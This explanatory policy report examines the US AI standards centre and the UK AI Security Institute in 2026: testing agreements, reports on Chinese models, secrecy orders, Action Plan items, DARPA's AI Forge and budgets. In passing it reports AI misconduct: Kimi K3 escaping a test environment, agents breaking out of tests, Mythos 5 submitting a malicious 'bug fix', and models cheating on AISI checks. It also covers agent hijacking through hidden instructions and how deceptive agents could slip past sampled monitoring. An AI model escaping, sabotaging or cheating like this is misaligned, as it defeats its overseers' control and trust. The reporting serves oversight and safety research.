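On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, CAISI said these built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It didn't name the earlier partners, presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, or say what had changed.

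The agreements let the centre test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the developer. Testing after release is useful because developers keep changing a model's filters, and users find tricks that testers didn't think of. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that the centre convenes.

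The centre can also test models in classified settings, which some of the most dangerous subjects require. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to ask questions whose correct answers are secret and run the model on computers cleared to hold those answers. The public would rarely see the results of such a test under any administration.

Any fixes that follow are still voluntary. But the centre more than doubled its list of partners within a year of June 2025, which a pessimist would hardly have predicted at the time.

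### What counts towards "more than 40"

CAISI also announced in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This is the best single figure for how much the centre has done, but it is imprecise. It appears to cover tests both before and after release, and perhaps other research with developers. CAISI did not break the figure down by year, company or subject, so forty evaluations could mean forty models, or ten models each tested for four kinds of danger. Some of the work must also date from the Biden years.

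The public has seen only a few of the results. The evaluations of named models that the centre is known to have published are these:

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China |
| November 2025 (tested) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
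| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Moonshot AI, China |

Five of these predate the May announcement, so the centre had published at most about one in eight of its evaluations. The share is lower if the 40 include only tests done under agreements, because testing open Chinese models doesn't require one.

The centre published two reports before June 2025, both about American models, and has published five since, all about Chinese ones. This matches its new instructions to assess adversaries' systems. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. One was tracking strategic competition with China, and two were about getting people at home and abroad to adopt American AI. The closest to testing American models for danger was supporting their "secure deployment".

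The change in what the centre publishes doesn't prove that its testing has changed in a similar way. The centre can report on a Chinese open model without exposing a partner's secrets or embarrassing a company that might then stop cooperating. The lack of published evaluations of American models also predates the new name, since the old institute published none in the first five months of 2025.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

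The two reports from July 2026 show what the centre can do when it is free to publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the centre finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the world's most capable open model at release. Overall it was about as good as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI's study that month also put leading open models four to seven months behind in cyber.

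The results on safeguards were mixed. In its published summary, CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. GLM-5.2 may be harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. An attacker can hijack an agent by, for instance, hiding instructions in a web page it will read. As with any open model, though, users can get round these protections.

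The centre compares models that took different tests using a method based on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method combines many results into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91% of them. On tasks that the first model solves only 1% of the time, the second solves about 9%. The same gap in points can therefore mean a large or a small difference in success rate, depending on how hard the task is.

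The second report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier, on 16 July, and planned to let people download it by the 27th. The way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a few cyber tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, which asks a model to turn each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. The model earns credit for steps along the way, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The top step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the machine. The other test was AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones".

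| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models. It had no successes in 41 tasks at the top step, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be above about 9%, while the American models succeeded nearly half the time. But it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, which no model had done before April 2026, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying to attack.

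The most worrying numbers in this report are for the American models, which on average turned about half of a set of recent Chrome vulnerabilities into full control of the target. However, the institutes tested them with safeguards disabled, and ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find such flaws. The report doesn't name these models. Anyone relying on the centre to learn about American AI now has to look at the comparison figures in its reports on Chinese AI.

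Both reports contain little about what the models do unprompted. In August, a researcher outside government found that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Nobody could have predicted the escape from the institutes' cyber scores, though the scores do suggest how much damage an escaped model might do.

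### How the reports stopped

By the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department had removed the section of its website describing the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Removing the page does not by itself cancel the agreements, and the text of the announcement is still available on a press-release service.

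On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had directed the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to DIGITIMES's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Mahasenan (2026) writes in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the White House cited national security. Officials do not seem to have given a fuller reason since.

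There is a reasonable case for secrecy. If a report names the best American model for writing exploits, criminals learn whose safeguards to attack, and if the report is detailed, foreign governments learn how far ahead American companies are. A report on an open Chinese model reveals much less. This would explain why the centre could still publish on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and why the second report did not name the American models. The administration may also have relaxed the order, or approved each report separately.

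The case for a complete ban on reports about American models is weaker, because Britain's AISI went on publishing such results. In 2026 it reported how often Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke into the same simulated network. Adversaries can read such results online despite an American ban, but the ban can stop the centre from telling the American public what it thinks the results mean.

The first known question from Congress came in a letter of 26 June, although an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November dates Congress's questions to August. In the letter, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help the whole field, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese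 models. He also wanted the centre to work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The GLM-5.2 report appeared three weeks after his letter, though nothing shows that he caused it.

Khanna's letter followed on 13 August. He asked why the Commerce Department had removed the web page, why the centre couldn't publish its assessments, and why its first two directors of 2026 had gone. His main complaint was that the centre had stopped publishing results on how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers, although the administration had told it in the Action Plan to evaluate this. The July reports support this complaint. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber-attacks, and propaganda doesn't appear among the key findings on GLM-5.2.

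National security concerns can't easily explain this, since a report that a Chinese chatbot avoids talking about Tiananmen Square wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. That autumn, the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the centre and got only a general statement about American leadership.

### Executive Order 14409

A week before the news of the halt, President Trump had signed an order that moved part of the government's testing behind closed doors. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a system that works roughly like this:

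1. The agencies build classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
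4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The idea is that, for example, a power company could use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals get hold of anything similar.

The developer's part is voluntary throughout, and the order rules out using this system as a licensing requirement. A company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold and release it the next day. (The restrictions that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month came from export controls, a separate power.)

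Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes them simply as 30 days before release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offers two days still complies. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

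A month would be enough for many cyber tests. AISI ran its hardest one on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. A month would barely be enough for a study of how much a model helps people with laboratory work, but the order doesn't call for one. It covers only cyber capabilities, not biological or chemical weapons. A model that tends to deceive its operators would be covered only if it were also good at hacking.

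The order doesn't mention the US centre. The three lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency. BGR notes that the May draft had gone straight to the director of NIST, so the signed order put the centre one step further from the process. The centre may matter more than this suggests, because Transformer wrote in July that it would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

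Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous. After mentioning sharing, the order gives the director "such a determination", which more naturally means deciding which models are covered. Under either reading, developers and researchers are the only people outside government with whom agencies are expected to share results.

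In an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. She suggests the government bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have government contracts.

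That seems a sensible compromise between publishing everything and trusting the NSA, though it could still be difficult if a developer grants access for only a few days. It also wouldn't tell the public anything, since the assessors would be using classified benchmarks.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026, and two days later an official confirmed this but gave no details. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

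The companies were only slightly better informed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Axios. But on 4 August, hours before a White House briefing for the industry, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. A developer that wasn't invited would have to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read it.

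An official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily publish something just because it wasn't classified. This suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified and that the White House chose not to release it. The testing methods and the criteria for covered models would go only to developers and researchers who needed them.

CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 9 October Liu wrote that there was no public definition of a covered frontier model and no published standard for choosing trusted partners. There is no sign that the framework has come out since.

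The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it couldn't ignore the risks. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the attempt has worked. If a model scores badly, outsiders won't know whether its developer delayed the launch in response or ignored the score.

### What still comes out

The centre has continued to produce benchmarks and guidance, so the Associated Press was too sweeping when it wrote in November 2026 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The two July reports also contradict that claim. The centre's work has always included more than evaluations. According to NIST's news listings, by spring 2026 it had also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies adopt them.

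The most substantial recent example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI released on 28 October. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it came from a research agreement announced in February 2025, so the project has continued through two changes of the centre's name. Scale offered to build a test in a national security field, and the government chose chemistry.

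DualChem has 600 questions, chosen by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. Its questions are ambiguous, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas older tests consist mostly of openly harmful requests. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%.

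Scale found no pattern of models refusing questions with high risk and little benefit and answering those with low risk and high benefit, as a sensible model would. Models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use but answered it anyway. Their judgements of how serious a question was also differed a lot from the experts'.

DualChem doesn't show how much danger this creates. A correct answer gives a would-be poisoner little help if the same information is in a textbook, and a wrong answer could ruin the attempt. To measure uplift, meaning the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows, researchers usually have to compare people who use the model with people who don't. On 24 November NIST published the centre's draft guidance on evaluating uplift and asked for comments, so the staff are at least working on this harder measurement.

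That autumn NIST also published the centre's "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", which covers preparing for and responding to incidents while AI systems are being trained and evaluated. It followed a summer in which agents had broken out of several companies' tests, and is probably the centre's closest public work to loss of control.

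### Stopped, or only out of sight?

| Work | Last clear public sign | Likely state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports devoted to American models | December 2024 | Stopped |
| Published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Before July 2026 | Stopped |
| Reports on what Chinese models can do | August 2026 | Unclear |
| Testing of American models | July 2026 | Probably continuing |
| Benchmarks and guidance | November 2026 | Continuing |

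There is fairly good evidence that the centre was still testing American models up to the summer. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing as before. The Kimi K3 report also includes results for American models with their safeguards disabled, so developers must have given one of the two institutes access to those versions. That institute may have been AISI, which built the simulated network and has run American models on it many times.

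The evidence of testing is thinner for the autumn. Scale ran the DualChem tests, and writing guidance documents doesn't require access to unreleased models. No report suggests that a company has withdrawn from its agreement, but a company that had withdrawn would have little reason to announce it.

Outsiders could once also follow the centre's work through developers' own documents. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by the US centre. The Americans may have found nothing that AISI had missed, or they may have reported their findings through classified channels that the developers couldn't mention. The documents would show the same gap if the centre had quietly cut back its testing.

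## What became of the interpretability and evaluation items in the US AI Action Plan?

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the US centre's name. The plan recommended twelve actions on understanding, testing and controlling AI systems. By late 2026, work was visible on eight of them, though much of it continued what the centre and NIST were already doing. The main new programme is a $40 million research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Sixteen months after the plan was published, the programme's website still showed no awards.

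### Twelve recommendations

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page lists 30 headings, three of which cover interpretability and evaluation. The text below follows the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The first heading covers interpretability, control and robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. The plan recommends that DARPA "launch" a technology programme on all three with the US centre and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. It asks the government to "prioritize" the same subjects in a forthcoming national plan for AI research, led by the White House science office. It also says that the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the centre, NSF and academic partners "should coordinate" a hackathon in which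 university researchers would test AI systems for weaknesses. The DARPA recommendation is the firmest of the three because one agency is in charge and outsiders can see whether it has launched anything, while nobody is in charge of the hackathon.

The second heading, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", has five actions:

- NIST, including the centre, should "publish" guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes.
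- NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies should "support" the science of measuring AI.
- The centre should "convene" agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned.
- The Energy Department and NSF should "invest" in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings.
- The Commerce Department should "convene" the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with NIST on measurement.

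The third heading covers national security risks in frontier models. The centre should evaluate these models with their developers, and check adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It should also work with the security agencies to build and maintain the tests, updating them as needed. Federal agencies should prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

None of the twelve items has a deadline or a budget, and the only numerical target is the two meetings a year. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes the whole plan as setting nonbinding goals. But the plan uses stronger verbs elsewhere, recommending that the government "mandate" that agencies give suitable employees access to language models, and "require" federally funded institutions to buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, with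 enforcement of that requirement.

The verb "publish" also never appears under the third heading. The administration reportedly told the centre in June 2026 to stop reporting on leading models, which didn't contradict anything the plan recommended about American models.

### Interpretability for soldiers

The plan argues that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". A careful commander would not use a model that usually identifies vehicles correctly in satellite images if nobody could tell when it was about to be wrong. The plan seeks interpretability breakthroughs so that the United States can use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in such settings.

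People worried about loss of control share the plan's premise that AI systems are poorly understood, but they fear that somebody will deploy a system whose aims nobody understands. They want interpretability research partly to learn when not to deploy a system. They and the plan's supporters could fund the same experiment, but they would respond differently if the research failed. By the plan's reasoning, failure would mean that the military gets less use out of AI. People worried about loss of control would see it as a reason to slow the development of more capable models, and the plan makes no recommendation for that case.

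According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", although it seems to allude to the subject through national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation read the interpretability section as "a call for major investment", a generous reading because the section specifies no amount of funding. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, instead listed interpretability among the plan's gaps.

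The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the research but had also argued that the government should favour interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes work. The plan doesn't include this. Its condition for buying from developers of large language models is that their systems be free from "top-down ideological bias". The omission is odd, because the plan's own argument is about models too opaque to trust with people's lives. Favouring interpretable systems would have given companies a commercial reason to work on the problem.

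### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF jointly developed AI Forge, the programme the plan had asked for, in collaboration with the centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, quotes the plan's recommendation word for word and mentions conversations with the people who wrote the plan. The recommendation therefore very probably caused the programme. No one can show this for most of the other eleven recommendations.

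In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. In June DARPA published 15 research challenges based partly on the workshop. DARPA argues that companies underfund this research because it has no immediate commercial payoff.

Much of the guide is closer to worries about loss of control than the plan was. DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which covers most of what other researchers call alignment. One stated purpose of the control research is "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". One challenge concerns goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. For example, a drone trained to follow trucks that always stay on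 roads may have learned to follow roads. Another challenge is to build sandboxes, sealed environments for AI agents, on the assumption that the agent inside may have goals of its own. DARPA mentions an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" as an example of what the sandboxes should contain. It also wants tests that capable agents can't game by noticing that they are being tested, the problem that the Alignment Project's Tübingen team is studying.

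DARPA's requirements still reflect the military setting, since teams have to add control without slowing the mission. Approving every agent action in advance would take too long, so DARPA suggests "risk-tiered verification", in which only high-stakes actions wait for approval and monitors check the rest later or by sampling. This suits an agent that makes honest mistakes but is less reassuring with a deceptive one, which could do its damage through steps that each look minor. Such a system might well have let through the malicious "bug fix" that Mythos 5 submitted during AISI's test.

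By late November DARPA had regrouped the challenges into nine under four headings. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the website of the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists one called "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". It falls under the question of whether people can keep authority over agents as automated capabilities grow. The administration had refused to talk about AI safety in Paris, but it was now asking universities how to keep control of AI systems that do research by themselves.

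### Who can apply, and for how much

Only American universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge, and team leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Each institution may submit one proposal per cycle, so a university with three good alignment groups has to choose between them. AISI's Alignment Project was far more open. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains that a non-profit, Riverside Research, runs the competition. A governing council selects teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who get 12 months to produce results.

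DARPA tried to reach alignment researchers. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call for universities to describe their capabilities, appeared on LessWrong, where many of these researchers post. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. The winning teams should publish their work under permissive open-source licences, so the public should see more of their work than of the centre's tests.

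The only total for the programme comes from an announcement by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. It lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the joint interests of the department and NSF, but doesn't give the period the money covers or how much each agency would pay. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs. If every project received the maximum, $40 million would fund 26 projects, or fewer if it also had to cover computing and administration.

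In late August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first cycle had closed by the autumn, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The home page listed no winners in late November, though some universities may have been negotiating contracts by then.

### NIST's new test platform

In July 2026 NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform where developers can volunteer their models for testing. It is designed to deal with contamination, which occurs when a public test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. NIST keeps its test data in a closed environment so that developers can't train on it, and provides common data, metrics and scoring.

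NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the platform's first three tasks, in which models that handle both pictures and text analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A poor score might usefully put a laboratory off using a model, but it doesn't show whether the model would help an attacker or deceive its operator. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) therefore seems wrong, for now, to describe AITE as focused on analysing the safety of models. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory manages the platform, not the US centre. Keeping test data secret, as AITE does, would also suit tests of dangerous capabilities, and NIST plans to add more tasks.

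The centre's own work on measurement is closer to the risks in the plan. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST described a simulated version of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, in which the centre tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. The centre also built an automated attacker that uses an evolutionary search, trying many attacks, then repeatedly varying and retesting the more successful ones. The number of rounds it needs indicates how hard the model is to exploit. NIST reported that standard security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts like this.

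### Guidelines and webinars

NIST has published a good deal of evaluation guidance. By March 2026 it had released draft practices for automated tests, a document on the statistics of evaluation and another on monitoring AI systems after deployment. In August ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported on a further draft, the "TEVV-Athlon" framework, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

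The centre's partnership with the General Services Administration, which Edwards mentions in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), may matter more than any of these documents, because agencies can ignore a guideline but a developer could lose a sale over a test done before a purchase. It is unclear whether the partnership has affected any purchase yet.

In its slides, NIST matched the recommendation for meetings "at least twice per year" with a series of public webinars. The March webinar, on international AI standards, attracted over 1,700 registrations. The plan had given the job to the centre, but the Information Technology Laboratory ran the webinars. Two webinars satisfy the recommended frequency, but they are a poor substitute for in-person meetings where government testers and researchers compare what went wrong.

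### All twelve actions

"Unclear" in this table means there is no good evidence either way. "None separate" means any money came from an agency's general budget.

| Action | Responsible | Money found | Begun? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness programme | DARPA, with the centre and NSF | $40m | Yes | Two sets of challenges, no announced awards |
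| Priority in national research plan | White House science office | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hackathon | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the centre, NSF | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Evaluation guidelines | NIST, including the centre | None separate | Yes | Several drafts, partnership with the General Services Administration |
| Science of measurement | NIST, Energy, NSF | None separate | Yes | AITE, hijacking tests |
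| Meetings twice a year | The centre | None | Partly | Webinars by another part of NIST |
| Testbeds | Energy, NSF | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| NIST AI Consortium | Commerce | None separate | Before the plan | Over 290 members, redesign pending in March |
| Tests of frontier models | The centre and other agencies | None separate | Before the plan | Over 40 evaluations by May, few published |
| Tests of adversaries' systems | The centre and security agencies | None separate | Yes | Five reports on Chinese models |
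| Recruitment of AI researchers | NIST, the centre, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | None | Unclear | NIST asked its advisers for ideas in March |
| Building national security tests | The centre and security agencies | None separate | Before the plan | Work shared across six agencies and departments |

NIST's slides don't mention the hackathon, but this is weak evidence that nothing happened, because they also don't mention AI Forge, whose workshop had taken place two months earlier. DARPA did plan hackathons in another programme, CLARA, which it started in February 2026 to combine machine learning with formal logical reasoning. According to Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, these hackathons are for comparing the work of CLARA's own teams, so they don't fulfil the plan's recommendation.

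### Did the recommendations cost anything?

Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants, in the name of global competition. A sceptic could go further and argue that the three sections on understanding and testing AI in a document called "Winning the Race" are for show, because they bind nobody, cost nothing and give officials something to cite when asked about risk.

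The table supports much of this. Only one row includes a sum of money. The rows on national security tests largely repeat tasks the Commerce Department had given the centre in June 2025, so that work would probably have continued without the plan. The meetings show that an agency can nominally complete an item with little effort.

AI Forge, the item closest to what pessimists care about, is the exception. It has funding and a research agenda that openly addresses misaligned agents. A recommendation without a budget can also help, because officials can use it to defend their decisions. Even in this administration, a DARPA programme manager could cite the President's own plan to justify spending on AI control.

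But the programme is slow and fairly small. The Alignment Project opened a week after the plan came out and had announced its grants by February 2026. The $40 million is only slightly more than that fund's $36 million, although the American government is far richer. The administration is also spending much more on putting AI to use than on research into controlling it. The Energy Department has awarded $159 million to 12 projects that apply AI to science, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The average award is about $13 million, nearly nine times the most that an AI Forge team could get in the first cycle.

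### What the plan took out

The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. This went further than the British decision to drop bias from AISI's work, because AISI continued to study whether chatbots mislead voters.

Other recommendations in the plan aimed to weaken regulators. One called for a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden, to make sure that none "unduly burden AI innovation". Another would have agencies consider limiting AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. These recommendations are in tension with the section on evaluations, which suggests that regulators should over time "explore" using test results when they apply existing law. Regulators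 are less likely to do this if they expect Washington to second-guess their cases.

In March 2026, eight months after the plan, NIST still listed the revised risk framework as upcoming, even though the administration plainly wanted the revision and deleting a few terms from a document is much easier than starting a research programme. The delays to AI Forge may therefore be due more to the ordinary pace of government than to reluctance about safety.

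## Who works at the institutes, with what money, and under whom?

The AI Action Plan gave the US centre a role in eight of its twelve actions on understanding and testing AI, but no budget for any of them. In 2026 the centre had about $15 million to spend, while AISI had £66 million and more than three times the staff. The centre lost two directors between April and July, and by the autumn its officials were reportedly answering to the White House. AISI got a new director and lost its chief scientist that summer, but with much less turmoil.

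### Two budgets

In June 2026 AISI listed on its website funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The £66 million may be an old figure, because parts of the page were out of date. For example, AISI still listed its grant money as over £15 million, the size of the Alignment Project at its launch.

Congress provides the US centre's regular funding, $10 million a year. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a commercial blog about grants, traces this to the spending bill for the 2026 financial year, which gave NIST, the centre's parent agency, $55 million for AI. If that is right, the centre got less than a fifth of NIST's AI money.

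The rest comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. It awarded $10 million to the US AI Safety Institute in July 2024, under Biden. According to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), the institute was to build evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, and help agencies that had no standard way of checking AI systems before using them. GSA called the award an investment, but Transformer calls it a loan split across two years and counts half of it, $5 million, towards the centre's 2026 funding. Once the loan runs out, the centre's funding will return to $10 million unless Congress passes one of the bills that would raise it, and the centre may have to make repayments out of that funding.

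Figures for the years before 2026 are patchy. A dash in this table means there is no reliable figure or name.

| Year | Institute | Budget | Staff | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | UK | – | Dozens | Oliver Ilott |
| 2024 | US | $10m one-off award | – | Elizabeth Kelly |
| 2025 | UK | – | – | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont (interim) |
| 2025 | US | – | – | Kelly until early in the year, then – |
| 2026 | UK | £66m | Hundreds, over 100 of them technical | Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete |
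| 2026 | US | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | Less than a third of AISI's | Collin Burns, Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) |

The British staff numbers come partly from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the September 2026 announcement that the foundation had hired an AISI strategist. AISI grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" during her two years there. About nineteen months of that period came after the renaming, so most of the growth probably did too.

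### Six times or eight times?

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times the centre's funding. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, put the centre's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. The loan explains most of the difference, since Transformer evidently included it and the Associated Press left it out. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times the centre's $15 million with the loan and 8.8 times its $10 million without it. One-ninth would therefore have been closer than one-eighth.

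Transformer also says AISI has more than three times the centre's staff, which is harder to turn into a headcount. If "hundreds" means 200 to 300 people at AISI, the centre has fewer than 100, and possibly fewer than 70. The centre's $15 million budget also suggests a staff of about this size. If each employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 75 people and leave nothing for computing.

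Transformer reports that many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But a team of that size can't easily absorb the loss of a few senior people.

### New heads at AISI

Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, led it through the renaming. In August 2025 the government made him interim director general for AI at the science department, and the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists AISI among his responsibilities. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced him at AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to cement AISI's focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a step towards security and defence and "away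 from safety".

Beaumont's appointment as director was better evidence for the pessimists than the new name was, because a director influences what the staff work on. But under Beaumont, AISI published its first tests of models for misalignment, a study of whether Claude would sabotage safety research, and a finding that every model it checked had cheated. As a spy agency veteran, Beaumont may well have found it natural to treat a deceptive AI agent as a security threat.

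Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026. The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a start-up founder and long-standing government adviser who helped set up AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, stayed through all of this. Since August 2025 she has also been the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between AISI and Downing Street (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Transformer still listed her in both jobs in July 2026. This gives AISI a direct route to the prime minister, but only part of Leung's time.

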